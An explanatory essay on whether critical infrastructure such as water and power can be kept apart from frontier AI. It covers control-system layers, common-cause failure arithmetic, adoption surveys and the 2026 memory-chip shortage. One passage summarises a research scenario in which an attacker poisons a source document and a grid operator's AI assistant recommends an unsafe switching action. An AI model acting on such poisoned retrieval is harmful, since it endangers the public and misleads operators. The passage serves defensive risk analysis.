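# Can critical infrastructure be separated from frontier AI supply chains?

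## What a separate technology track for critical infrastructure would mean

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, the economy or national security, such as power, water, transport, communications and health care. Most of these systems rely on computers that control physical equipment. Much of that computing is old and simple compared with frontier AI, which means the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the agents built on them (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision). Basic jobs such as pumping water into a tank don't require a language model. In principle, then, a country could keep its critical systems on a separate track, a set of technologies that engineers design, supply, update and run independently of frontier AI.

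Separation is difficult because operators of power grids, waterworks and hospitals buy their chips, software, cloud services and maintenance from many of the same companies that build or supply frontier AI. AI capabilities, AI-made components, flaws and dependence can therefore pass into a system that its owner meant to keep separate, which is called leakage. The harm it can do depends a good deal on which part of the system it reaches.

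### The parts of a water utility

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the computers that run pumps and valves. Office information technology (IT) handles email, accounts and documents. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US standards agency NIST, OT is used in all sixteen sectors that the US government classes as critical infrastructure.

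At a town's drinking water utility, for example, a sensor in a hilltop tank measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer at the pumping station. The PLC compares the reading with a set point, the target level an engineer has chosen, and starts or stops the pump. The sensor then measures the new level, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a control loop. Control loops run continuously, and according to NIST, each cycle can take from milliseconds to minutes. The program inside the PLC is usually a short set of fixed rules.

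The utility has dozens of such sites and runs them remotely through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects their readings by radio, telephone line or fibre, displays them in a control room and sends back the operators' commands. Because each PLC controls its own site, the pump can keep working if the radio link drops for an hour. A database called a historian stores past readings for engineers who plan maintenance. Billing and email run on a separate office network. According to NIST, the software vendor usually makes any changes to OT software, and support usually comes from a single vendor. The company that sold the control system therefore tends to stay involved for as long as the system is in use.

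The Purdue model, the standard way to divide industrial networks into layers, sorts all this equipment by its distance from the physical process. In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cyber security agencies, used the model in joint guidance with allied agencies to show where AI is already used or could be. The table lists the AI uses from that guidance alongside the parts of the water utility.

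| Purdue level | In the water utility | AI uses listed by CISA and ASD's ACSC |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Level sensor, pump, valve | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs at the pumping stations | Small pre-trained models in some modern PLCs, for example to spot anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA system and control-room screens | Early warning of equipment faults |
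| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian, maintenance planning | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Email, billing, analysis of exported data | Language models and agents for office work; threat detection |

Outside vendors have no level of their own. Their connections can enter at several.

Language models, the kind of AI closest to the frontier, are typically found at the top of the table, while the lower levels mostly use narrower predictive models. The layering also determines which systems may communicate. NIST recommends firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a billing computer at level 4 can't reach a PLC directly. A data diode is stricter because it lets data flow in only one direction, so the office can receive readings but can't send commands back through it.

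Engineers once built OT to run without any outside connection, but few utilities still have that complete isolation. Lee (2026) writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that controls moved from mechanical to digital over the past 40 years, and networks moved from isolated to internet-style over the past 30. Cost savings drove much of the move to internet-style networks, and cloud services have continued it.

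### Equipment that outlasts the AI around it

NIST puts the lifetime of IT components at three to five years and that of OT components at 10 to 15, and notes that an entire OT system can last more than 20. Replacement is slow because even a brief stoppage may be unacceptable. Operators have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead, test the new software exhaustively and install it in stages. Some older equipment runs on operating systems that no vendor supports any more.

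Frontier AI developers release new models every few months, while a PLC ordinarily works for ten to fifteen years. One that the water utility installed in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, would reach the end of its working life between 2032 and 2037. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of EU businesses using AI rose from 8.1% to 20.0%, according to *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, an article on data.europa.eu, the EU's open-data portal.

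The town's pumping stations are already largely on a separate technology track because of their age, though nobody planned it. AI can come in more easily through the office software, the tools for analysing historian data and the vendor's own working methods than through a new controller, because these all change faster than the control equipment at the pumping station.

### Four degrees of separation

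People use "separating infrastructure from AI" to mean very different things, so this section distinguishes four degrees of separation, from the mildest to the most demanding. Each degree keeps the requirements of the milder ones. "AI" here means models that learn from data, including language models and agents. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that a broader definition would also include ladder logic, the fixed rules that many PLCs run. Under that definition, ordinary automated pumps would count as AI.

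**No AI in the control loop** means that no model starts the pump or changes a set point by itself. A model may still advise an operator, who then decides. The town's utility meets this standard as long as its PLCs run fixed rules, but it would no longer do so if a replacement PLC used a built-in model to balance the load between pumps. CISA and ASD's ACSC write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

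**No AI in engineering, maintenance or security work.** This condition applies to the people who support the control loop: the engineer who programs the PLC, the contractor who plans repairs, the analyst who watches the network for intruders. Our utility almost certainly fails this test, and may have failed it before language models existed. In a 2024 workshop report, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that infrastructure providers have long relied on commercial security products that use AI to detect malicious activity. Unapproved use counts too. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research on frontier AI in critical infrastructure, uses the term "shadow AI" for AI that staff use without formal review or record, such as a public chatbot that a technician consults about a fault.

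**No suppliers shared with frontier AI.** A utility could ban AI from every job and still buy its network equipment from a company whose biggest hopes for growth are in AI data centres. Cisco sells industrial networks to utilities, and its *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026) also describes the company as "the critical infrastructure for the AI era". If such a supplier runs short of parts or ships a faulty update, the utility is affected even if it runs no AI itself. An ordinary water utility, with its office software and cloud storage, is far from this degree of separation.

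**No shared manufacturing base.** This degree of separation would require suppliers to use factories, tools and materials that the AI industry does not use. Most industrial controllers contain mature-node chips, which chipmakers produce with older processes than those used for leading AI processors, but this falls well short of a separate industry. A water utility could not create one through its own purchasing; a government would have to build or protect the factories.

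### What crosses the boundary

Leakage takes four forms, and a measure that stops one may do nothing about another.

A capability crosses when a product the utility already has gains a new AI function. For example, a routine update to the control-room software might add a feature that summarises the night's alarms, though nobody at the utility asked for it. This route is common. S&P Global (2026) surveyed IT and business staff at utilities and oil and gas companies about where their AI had come from over the previous 12 months. 46% said it came as an upgrade or add-on to an existing application and 45% said it came embedded in hardware, nearly as many as the 49% who said it came from the company's own developers.

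Dependence means that something stops working without the AI supplier. Suppose the utility gets its pumping schedule each evening from a hosted model that forecasts demand. If the service goes down or the company behind it folds, no schedule comes. Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, asks operators to plan for losing AI suppliers in this way after a slump in the AI market. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely on a model for years may also lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

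Flaws are errors that come with a product. For example, a model that recommends chlorine doses may have been trained on data from river water. If the utility opens a new well in a dry summer, the recommendations become slightly wrong. The agencies call this model drift, a loss of accuracy when conditions change. An ordinary programming mistake in an update can do as much damage. If many utilities use the same product, one flaw can disable several supposedly independent systems at once, which is called a common-mode failure.

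The pump manufacturer's remote connection to the pumping station, which its technicians use to diagnose faults, is also a path into the system. An intruder who steals a technician's password can use it, and so can an AI agent if the manufacturer starts using one for diagnostics. Hosted AI tools create more of these paths when they need continuous access to plant data, which is why CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the utility sends data out without allowing persistent inbound access.

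The four often occur together. Thapa and colleagues imagine an electricity transmission operator that installs a vendor's AI assistant to help sort incidents and plan maintenance. The assistant looks up manuals, incident tickets and the vendor's advisories. An attacker who never touches the grid's own controls tampers with one of those sources, and during an emergency the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like standard procedure. A tired operator, short of time, accepts it. In this example, the assistant is the capability the utility bought, its lookups gave the attacker access, and the corrupted document supplied the flaw.

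A data diode on the water utility's network would stop an intruder from getting in through the office network, but it wouldn't protect against a flaw in software that an engineer had already installed or restore a missing forecast. Isolation is the ability to disconnect a system from all other networks and keep it running. It closes off access only if the utility has kept its dependence on outside services low. With bounded deployment, the utility instead adopts a capability but limits its authority, its connections and the damage it could do.

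### How far AI has already entered critical sectors

Official statistics show that 34% of electricity and utilities companies in the EU used AI in 2025, compared with 20% of all companies. Transport and storage was among the sectors that data.europa.eu puts generally below 12%. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* records a 2021 figure of 9% for electricity, gas and water supply, a similar though perhaps not identical grouping. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of all U.S. businesses used AI in early May 2026, as did 37% of businesses with at least 250 employees.

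These counts probably miss some use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of US firms used AI in a business function around the turn of the year. Workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms, including some that had not formally adopted it.

The numbers in industry surveys are far higher. S&P Global found that 35% of the energy and utilities companies it surveyed had "fully integrated" generative AI, which produces text, images or code. 27% had fully integrated AI agents, compared with 18% across all industries. The surveyed companies meant about a quarter of the AI projects they had funded in the past year to act without human intervention, but they had terminated 34% of the AI projects they had started.

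Surveys disagree widely about how many water utilities use AI at scale. Cisco found that 62% of utilities were deploying it at scale in their industrial operations, while WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026) found 2%. Cisco surveyed decision-makers at several kinds of utilities with revenues above $100 million, and it counted "broad deployment across multiple sites" as scale; only 17% described their deployment as mature. Cisco also sells the networks that such projects need. WaterWorld surveyed about a hundred water professionals. Its figure is more consistent with the American Water Works Association's *State of the Water Industry Report* (2026), which describes utilities as "cautiously exploring" AI, and with *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (2023), which reported that 12 of 49 randomly sampled large US water utilities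 had used some form of AI, mostly in experiments or partial models. A mid-sized town's waterworks probably looks more like WaterWorld's respondents than Cisco's.

None of these figures shows how much AI has reached the control loop. Lee reports that early adopters are moving AI into the loop and that some are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms, but gives no count. AI's use in security is better documented. Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report* describes a survey of critical infrastructure organisations by the security firm Bridewell, in which 36% used AI to automate incident response. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports on a survey sponsored by two security vendors. Only 5.0% of its industrial respondents had an AI agent in production for OT security, and 11.9% had formally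 reviewed which of the decisions they leave to AI could disturb the physical process, its safety equipment or plant operations.

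## Why shared technology spreads failures, and whether that justifies separation

The case for keeping critical systems on separate technology predates frontier AI. Dan Geer made it about the internet in *Resolved* (2013) and extended it to machine learning in *A Rubicon* (2018). Geer is a computer security specialist who was chief information security officer at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies. His argument is about dependence in general, so it applies to AI suppliers with few changes. Nuclear engineers also have a simple model that quantifies part of this argument.

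### From dependence to separate mechanisms

Geer starts from the premise that risk comes from dependence. A town that can't get water without its pumping software is exposed to everything that can go wrong with that software. It can either stop depending on the software or arrange a way to cope when it fails.

Dependence is also transitive, so an organization depends on whatever its suppliers depend on. Geer contrasts the internet with television. He never owned a television, and it makes no difference to him whether the people he relies on watch one. But someone at the end of a dirt road who has never been online still buys nails and petrol from businesses that need the internet. Similarly, a water utility that has banned AI still depends on it if the company that delivers its chlorine uses a hosted model to plan deliveries.

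Nobody can add up all these indirect dependencies, so people underestimate them and protect themselves only for the short run. Failures become rarer for a while, people mistake this for safety, and they come to depend on the system even more. Geer doesn't measure this loop, but he illustrates it with a well-studied example from aviation. Automation took over much of the flying and pilots' manual skills faded, which gave airlines a reason to automate further. He takes this account from the journalist William Langewiesche's work on the Air France crash of June 2009.

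In Geer's view, two kinds of cyber risk are large enough to threaten a whole country. The first is the loss of a service that has to be a single point of failure, such as the root of the domain name system (the internet's master directory). Governments can only guard such services heavily. The second is cascade failure, in which a fault in one place sets off faults elsewhere. The usual remedy is redundancy, meaning spare equipment that can take over. Redundancy works well against wear, because a second pump of the same make will probably still run when the first one's bearings wear out. But if an intruder stops the first pump through a flaw in its controller, the second pump's controller has the same flaw.

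Geer goes further and writes that redundancy adds to risk when the opponent is intelligent. This is true when each copy gives the intruder another way in, as two identical remote-access gateways would. A spare, identical pump probably does no harm, but it protects much less than the engineers who bought it expected.

Geer wants a different mechanism for the same job, such as a hand-operated valve beside a networked one, rather than more copies of the same mechanism. Manual mechanisms rarely share a way of failing, while software mechanisms usually do. He defines shared technology broadly, counting products from rival companies as one technology if they all follow the same internet standard, because a flaw in the standard affects every one of them. He therefore wants countries to keep an analogue option that people use continuously, and he supported a US Senate bill to that end, the Securing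 Energy Infrastructure Act. Countries have already paid for their manual equipment, and he thinks recreating it after it had fallen into disrepair would cost more than any of them could raise.

Diversity can also increase risk, though. Two different mechanisms protect against the loss of a function such as water supply, because both must fail before it stops. They help less when a single compromised device can do harm, for example by adding too much chlorine. A utility with two makes of dosing controller has two sets of flaws to fix, and an attacker can do harm by exploiting a flaw in either make.

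*A Rubicon* also argues that nobody should trust a learned algorithm unless people can examine, on demand, why it made a decision, and that they must insist on this before they depend on it. Afterwards, Geer writes, a return to simpler algorithms will be costly, "if even possible". Suppose a utility lets a model schedule its pumps and doesn't replace the schedulers who retire. If the model starts making odd choices three years later and nobody can explain them, the utility would have to hire and train new schedulers and work out the old rules again to withdraw it, all while keeping the town supplied. Geer was thinking of algorithms that modify themselves, and many models in industrial equipment stay fixed between updates. But the utility would face the same difficulty with a fixed model, because it would still have lost the staff and their knowledge.

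### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Common-mode failures can make backups far less useful than they look. The beta-factor model is the simplest way to calculate by how much.

Suppose that a pumping station has two backup generators, and each fails to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Now suppose that some failures have a cause that stops both generators at once, such as a bad batch of fuel. The model uses β (beta) for the share of each generator's failures that come from such a cause. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, explains in a handbook for risk analysts that the total failure probability Q then splits into an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a common part, βQ. Both generators fail if each fails by itself or if the common cause strikes:

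P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

With Q at 0.01 and β at 10%, the probability that both generators fail is 0.009² + 0.001, or about 0.0011. That is about eleven times the probability for independent generators, and the shared cause accounts for more than 90% of the total.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two backups both fail | Three backups all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
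| 1% | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |

If the generators failed independently, adding a third would make total failure a hundred times less likely. With β at 10%, it would reduce the risk by only about 7%, because bad fuel would stop the third generator too. Buying fuel from a second supplier would reduce the risk more.

Engineers often have to estimate β from the design. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), on digital control systems in nuclear plants, describes a method that scores a design in eight categories. The worst score in every category gives a β of 30%, and the best gives 0.1%. Such methods are useful because, as *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes, analysts generally know a lot about how often a component fails but very little about how often several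 fail together.

The model also assumes that a shared cause disables either everything or nothing, whereas bad fuel might stop two generators out of three. The NRC's plant models instead use alpha factors, which specify the share of failure events that involve one, two or three components. If 90% of failure events involve one generator, 8% involve two and 2% involve all three, the alpha-factor formula puts the chance of losing all three at about 0.0002, a fifth of the figure in the table.

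It can be hard to tell what two machines share. The Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee had both motor-driven and turbine-driven feedwater pumps so that one fault wouldn't stop them all. In 1998 the packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft, failed on both kinds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that equipment from a different manufacturer doesn't necessarily have a different design. A utility could run into the same problem by choosing two rival maintenance products that send their questions to the same AI model.

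β also changes with conditions. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI systems struggle with cascading failures and with crises that go beyond the assumptions in their training. Two models that make unrelated mistakes on ordinary days might therefore fail together in a record heatwave, when their operators need them most. The formula is even less reliable when there is an attacker, because it treats failures as chance events with a stable frequency. An intruder who knows a flaw can choose when to use it and can use it everywhere on the same night.

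### Two utilities with one supplier

One town's pumps usually can't fill another town's tanks, so neighbouring water utilities can't back each other up the way two generators can. They do lend each other repair crews and spare parts, but neither can spare them when both are in trouble at once.

If a thousand utilities each have a 1% chance of a serious outage in any year, ten will have one on average. If their outages are independent, a year with more than twenty is rare. If they all use the same control software and β is 10%, the average is still ten, but in a typical year nine or so fail by themselves, and about once in a thousand years all thousand fail together. Regulators who look only at average reliability would see no difference between the two situations. A country whose utilities share a hundred such products, each with its own flaws, should expect a collective failure about every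 ten years.

β depends on what the utilities share. If both get their pumping schedules from the same hosted model, an outage at the provider stops both, so for that kind of failure β is close to 100%. If each runs its own copy of the model, an outage at one leaves the other unaffected, but the copies will still make the same mistake when they receive similar data. If the two share only a supplier of controllers, a fault in the design affects both, while a damaged unit affects one.

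### Keeping AI out by default

Geer's argument allows a utility to use AI models widely, provided it keeps one practised way of supplying water that no model or network could disable. His evidence that such fallbacks work includes Beth Israel, a Boston hospital that lost the use of its computers in November 2002 after researchers accidentally overloaded the network with data. Staff went back to paper for four days. According to Geer, doctors and laboratory staff over 50 could cope because they had worked that way before, but most of the others couldn't, so the fallback depended on an ageing group of staff.

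Jennifer Sensiba goes further in *A Better Way To Look At AI Safety* (CleanTechnica, 2025) and suggests banning AI from the control of power generation, gas lines and water treatment. The reasoning comes from emergency management, in which a disaster happens only when a hazard meets something vulnerable. As computing gets cheaper, governments will find it harder to watch everyone who might build a dangerous AI system, but power stations and waterworks will stay few and easy to find. Inspectors already visit most of them regularly and could also check for unlawful AI.

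The best reason for separation by default is that adopting an AI product too early is harder to undo than adopting it too late. A utility that waits too long can still install the product later, probably in a better version, but one that adopts too early may find that it no longer has operators who can run the system manually. Separation also works even if nobody can predict which flaw will appear, which matters when the important dependencies have gone unnoticed.

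Enforcement would be harder than Sensiba suggests. AI often arrives in an upgrade to software that a utility already uses, so inspectors would have to examine every update as well as the equipment on site. They would also need a legal definition that covers a small neural network in a controller but excludes fixed rules for running pumps. Even a perfectly enforced ban would leave the shared suppliers in place.

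### Letting AI in with safeguards

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky share Geer's fear that dependence will become too costly to reverse. In *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, December 2026), they conclude that governments and companies should build resilience into AI systems now, while these are still entering infrastructure. They say AI is already becoming essential to managing the energy grid and protecting communications networks. As a precedent, they cite utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

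Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI itself depends on infrastructure, including data centres, power, water and telecommunications. This can make the dependence circular. If a blackout shuts down the data centre that hosts a grid operator's planning model, the operator has to restore power without the model, which can't run again until the power is back. They also expect AI to displace human workers, which would leave fewer people able to step in.

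Integration has a practical advantage over a ban, which may leave staff using AI without approval ("shadow AI"). A utility that permits a tool can keep a record of it, test it and limit what it can do. The money now going into AI could also pay for some of the precautions. Kolasky, in *From Code to Concrete*, calls for stress tests of the infrastructure AI runs on, to ensure that a failed component doesn't bring down whole systems. For example, a regulator could ask ten utilities to work for a day without their hosted models and record which ones were unable to.

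This position depends on resilience keeping pace with integration. Carnegie warns in its summary of the paper that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. If that continues, utilities will integrate first and become resilient later, if at all, and Geer's objection will apply in full.

According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US government to designate AI developers, data centres and AI hardware as critical infrastructure, with CISA leading on their cyber security. The group argues that a single attack on the AI industry could affect many other industries. Designation would bring federal help to the suppliers and might make such an attack less likely to succeed, but it wouldn't reduce the number of utilities that depend on the same few companies.

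Lee wants operators to install monitoring made for OT before they add much AI. He thinks too many of them already can't tell whether an incident was a cyberattack, a malfunction or a human error, because they don't record what happens on their industrial networks. A model that makes its own decisions adds another possible cause. He also wants operators to list their AI dependencies, test AI as strictly as they have always tested control systems, and stay able to run without AI, so his advice overlaps with Geer's more than his support for adoption might suggest.

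Lee's main figure is that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. His company, Dragos, sells such monitoring, and the organisations that buy it probably have larger security teams too, so monitoring may account for only part of the gap. Still, the beta-factor model ignores recovery time, and an outage that hits a hundred utilities for an afternoon is much less serious than one that lasts six weeks.

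The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, takes a similar view of defence. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026), based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, some of which are meant to help operators use AI to defend their control systems. But if many operators buy the same defensive product, they also share a new cause of failure. Security software usually needs wide access to the systems it guards, so a faulty product could do a lot of damage.

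### Whether slow adoption solves the problem

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, critical systems may stay largely separate for decades without a special policy. They write that AI methods can be invented quickly but can't be adopted faster than organisations change. Factories took nearly 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

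"AI as Normal Technology" cites an earlier review by the same researchers of about 50 high-stakes applications that predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as criminal risk scoring. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old, and none used transformers, the type of model behind today's language models. The paper attributes much of the delay in adopting newer methods to safety, because complex models are hard to test for every situation they will meet. It adds that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration often require such caution.

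Their example of what can go wrong is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from Epic, a company that sells medical records software. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of the inputs it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis, so in testing it had in effect been given part of the answer.

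Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why cautious organisations wait, but the hospitals in it didn't wait long enough. Health care is about as regulated as any sector, yet hospitals were using the tool before outsiders found the flaw, and every hospital that relied on the same model was exposed to that flaw.

The evidence from infrastructure is mixed. Water professionals report little AI use at scale, which fits the slow-adoption view. But *Moving fast doesn't have to break things*, from the privacy technology group OpenMined, lists uses by infrastructure operators ranging from SCADA data dashboards to real-time load management and, recently, decision-support tools that use several AI agents. Lee reports that early adopters are putting AI into control loops. The 50 applications also mostly involved judging people, and a company that balances electricity supply has different incentives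 from a court.

Slow adoption would limit only the AI that operators choose to use. It would not prevent faulty updates or shortages at shared suppliers, but it would give governments time to protect manual skills and question suppliers before operators depend on AI in the control loop.

### What utilities would give up by refusing AI

The strongest objection to separation is that refusing AI also makes infrastructure less reliable, and people can be harmed by an outage that a model would have prevented. Pendleton and colleagues list better disease diagnostics, safer transport and faster recognition of weaknesses in control equipment among the benefits already visible. *The Deferral Trap*, a white paper presented by SC Media, adds that delay is itself harmful because attackers improve while an operator waits, and the operator's staff gain no experience with AI defences.

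Measured benefits are harder to find. Narayanan and Kapoor report that trials with professionals generally find a modest gain. They also cite a US study from August 2024 in which generative AI assisted with 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Models have improved greatly since then, and a figure for the whole economy is weak evidence of what AI would add to running pumps or power lines. Lee's 37-day difference in containing ransomware is large, but it measures the effect of monitoring, which doesn't require AI. It therefore remains uncertain how much operators would lose by refusing AI in a control loop.

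The beta-factor model shows how large a reliability benefit must be to outweigh an increase in shared failures. Take two pumps that each fail with probability 0.01, with β, the share of each pump's failures that disable both, at 10%. Suppose an AI maintenance service halves each pump's failure probability but raises β to 30% because both pumps now depend on the same AI model. The chance of losing both pumps then rises from about 0.0011 to 0.0015. With each pump's failures halved, that chance falls only if β stays below about 21%.

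Sharing a product is sometimes the better choice. Two separate products that each fail with probability 0.01, independently of each other, fail together with probability 0.0001. If both sites instead share one product that is ten times as reliable, and 10% of its failures affect both sites (β = 10%), the chance of a joint failure is almost exactly the same, and each site fails a tenth as often. A small utility choosing between an excellent common product and two poor independent ones might reasonably pick the common one, as long as its main worry was accidents. The product's low rate of accidental failure would not protect the sites from an attacker who had found a flaw in it.

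Much of the benefit may also be available outside the control loop. The water utility can send pump readings out through a data diode, have a model forecast which bearings will wear out, and let a maintenance planner decide what to do. The PLC keeps running its fixed rules. If the forecast is wrong, a crew may replace a good bearing or miss a bad one, but the model can't shut off the pumps. The utility would still need to do its ordinary inspections, which would reduce the saving.

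## Chips, memory and grid equipment

A water utility that keeps every AI model out of its pumping stations still has to buy a new PLC when an old one fails. The replacement contains a processor, working memory and permanent storage, often of types that phones and laptops stopped using years ago. The memory shortage of 2026 showed that a boom in AI can disrupt the supply of even these older parts.

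### How AI memory displaces ordinary memory

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the working memory of most computers. Manufacturers sell it in generations, from DDR2 to today's DDR5. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips. Manufacturers make both on the same production lines, as Jishnu and Ansari (2026) note in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron control 95% of global supply, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Each company's factory space limits how many wafers (the silicon discs it cuts into chips) it can process in a week.

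HBM needs more of those wafers per bit than ordinary memory does. SemiAnalysis's *Scaling the Memory Wall* found that SK Hynix's DDR4 stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre and its HBM3 only 0.16, because the vertical connections between stacked chips take up room. That difference alone means HBM3 needs about 1.85 times as much silicon per bit. The full ratio is higher, probably because some chips fail during stacking. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) put it at three to one against DDR5. It will approach four to one with HBM4E, a version due in 2027, according to *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026) from TrendForce, a market research firm.

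Suppose a factory processes 100 wafers a week and gets one unit of DDR5 from each. If it moves 30 wafers to HBM, it makes 10 units of HBM and 70 of DDR5. Total output falls from 100 units to 80, although the factory still processes 100 wafers. If each unit of HBM took four wafers instead of three, the same 10 units would take 40 wafers and leave only 60 units of DDR5.

Controllers need very little memory. CSIS expects that one Nvidia processor could carry 384 gigabytes of HBM by 2027. Each gigabyte of HBM uses as much wafer capacity as three gigabytes of ordinary memory, so that processor's HBM would take the capacity for 1,152 gigabytes. Large flagship PLCs have at most 320 megabytes, according to ABI Research's *Strategies to Weather the Memory Crunch*, so the same capacity could supply about 3,600 of them. Memory chips are a small part of a controller's price, so PLC makers can afford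 to pay much more for them, but they buy too few to persuade a memory company to keep an old production line open.

Memory suppliers usually discontinue older products first. Older chips hold fewer bits and sell for less, so each wafer brings in less revenue, and their buyers are spread across many small markets. According to TrendForce, the big suppliers announced in 2025 that they would discontinue some of their older products.

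High profits on HBM are only part of the explanation. By March 2026, Micron's chief executive reported better margins on the company's other memory than on HBM, according to TrendForce's *While DDR5 Margins Reportedly Surpass HBM* (2026). But Micron had already agreed prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026. Higher margins on ordinary memory also give manufacturers more reason to make modern server chips than the old types that controllers use.

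### How the shortage reached a standard from 2003

TrendForce's *Consumer DRAM Shortages Extend to DDR2 Products* (2026) describes how the shortage spread. When the three big suppliers cut DDR4 production, DDR4 buyers turned to smaller Taiwanese companies such as Nanya and Winbond. Those companies couldn't meet the demand either, and moved their production lines to whichever products paid best. Some device makers then redesigned DDR4 products to use DDR3, and some DDR3 products to use DDR2, while Winbond was gradually leaving the DDR2 business.

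DDR2 memory first shipped in 2003 (Popa, *The AI memory crisis just hit DDR2*, 2026). TrendForce estimated that DDR2 contract prices rose 55% to 60% in the second quarter of 2026 and forecast a further rise of 35% to 40% in the third, which would more than double prices in six months. Its third-quarter forecast for conventional DRAM as a whole was a rise of only 13% to 18% (TrendForce, *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26*, 2026).

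Permanent storage ran short as well. In September, *NOR Flash and SLC NAND production are under threat* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that manufacturers were moving capacity from these two types of memory to more profitable chips. NOR flash often holds the program that a small device reads when it powers up. Single-level (SLC) NAND stores one bit in each cell, which makes it durable enough for equipment that runs for decades. For a simple PLC, NOR flash and SLC NAND may matter more than DRAM.

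A controller maker can't easily switch to whatever memory is available. The processor often determines which generation of memory a controller can use, as the electronics distributor Avnet explains in *Memory is breaking product plans*. A PLC maker that loses its supply of DDR3 may have to choose a new processor, redesign the circuit board and retest the whole controller.

### What has happened to industrial controllers

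Most of the evidence concerns other products. TrendForce's DDR2 figures come from its research on consumer DRAM, and CSIS writes mainly about phones, laptops and cars. In NCTA's *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026), nine trade associations from telecommunications, medical devices, carmaking and retail, but none representing power or water utilities, asked the US government to act. They warned of higher costs for maintaining telecommunications networks and risks to the production of medical devices.

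The best evidence on controllers comes from the companies that sell them. Rockwell Automation (2026), a large American PLC maker, told customers in March that AI data centres had driven up demand for memory, other chip components and critical metals, and that the resulting costs were one reason for its April price rise. It also cited tariffs, but didn't say how much each contributed.

KUNBUS, a German company that builds industrial controllers around Raspberry Pi computers, added a memory surcharge to only two of its more powerful models in February and spared five simpler ones (*Temporärer RAM-Zuschlag ab 16.02.2026*, 2026). According to *Information about our RAM and eMMC surcharges* (2026) on its Revolution Pi site, on 2 April the company extended the surcharge to devices with 1 gigabyte of memory, which cost €10 more, and raised it from €26 to €70 for those with 8 gigabytes. In July it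 added a charge for storage chips.

ABI Research reports that Beckhoff, Emerson and Siemens, three of the largest suppliers of industrial automation, face higher component costs and longer lead times. But Siemens kept its automation hardware prices in the Netherlands unchanged on average in January, according to its price letter *Prijsbrief FY26* (2026), though it raised the price of the first-generation S7-1200, a small PLC, by 7%. The chipmaker Infineon also announced price increases for some of its chips, and SemiMedia's *Infineon issues price increase notice amid rising semiconductor costs* (2026) attributes the increases largely to geopolitical tensions.

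None of these companies reports that a utility has had to go without a controller. An extra €70 is small compared with the cost of sending a crew to a pumping station, but a long wait is more serious. Trenz Electronic makes circuit modules for embedded devices, and its *Note on the current memory market situation* (2026) warned that memory could take 12 months or more to arrive. If a PLC maker runs out of parts for that long, a utility whose controller fails and has no spare would have to run the site by hand.

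Simple equipment is somewhat less exposed. ABI Research calculates that virtual PLCs, which run as software on an ordinary industrial computer, need 3 to 32 times as much memory as conventional ones. A utility that switches to virtual PLCs will buy more of the parts that AI companies also want.

### AI inside the chip, and AI in its design

The shortage is an example of dependence, but hardware can also bring AI capability into infrastructure. Chipmakers now build general processors with AI accelerators, which are circuits that quickly perform the multiplications in a neural network. In 2024, Texas Instruments introduced a microcontroller with an accelerator for tasks such as detecting electrical faults in solar equipment.

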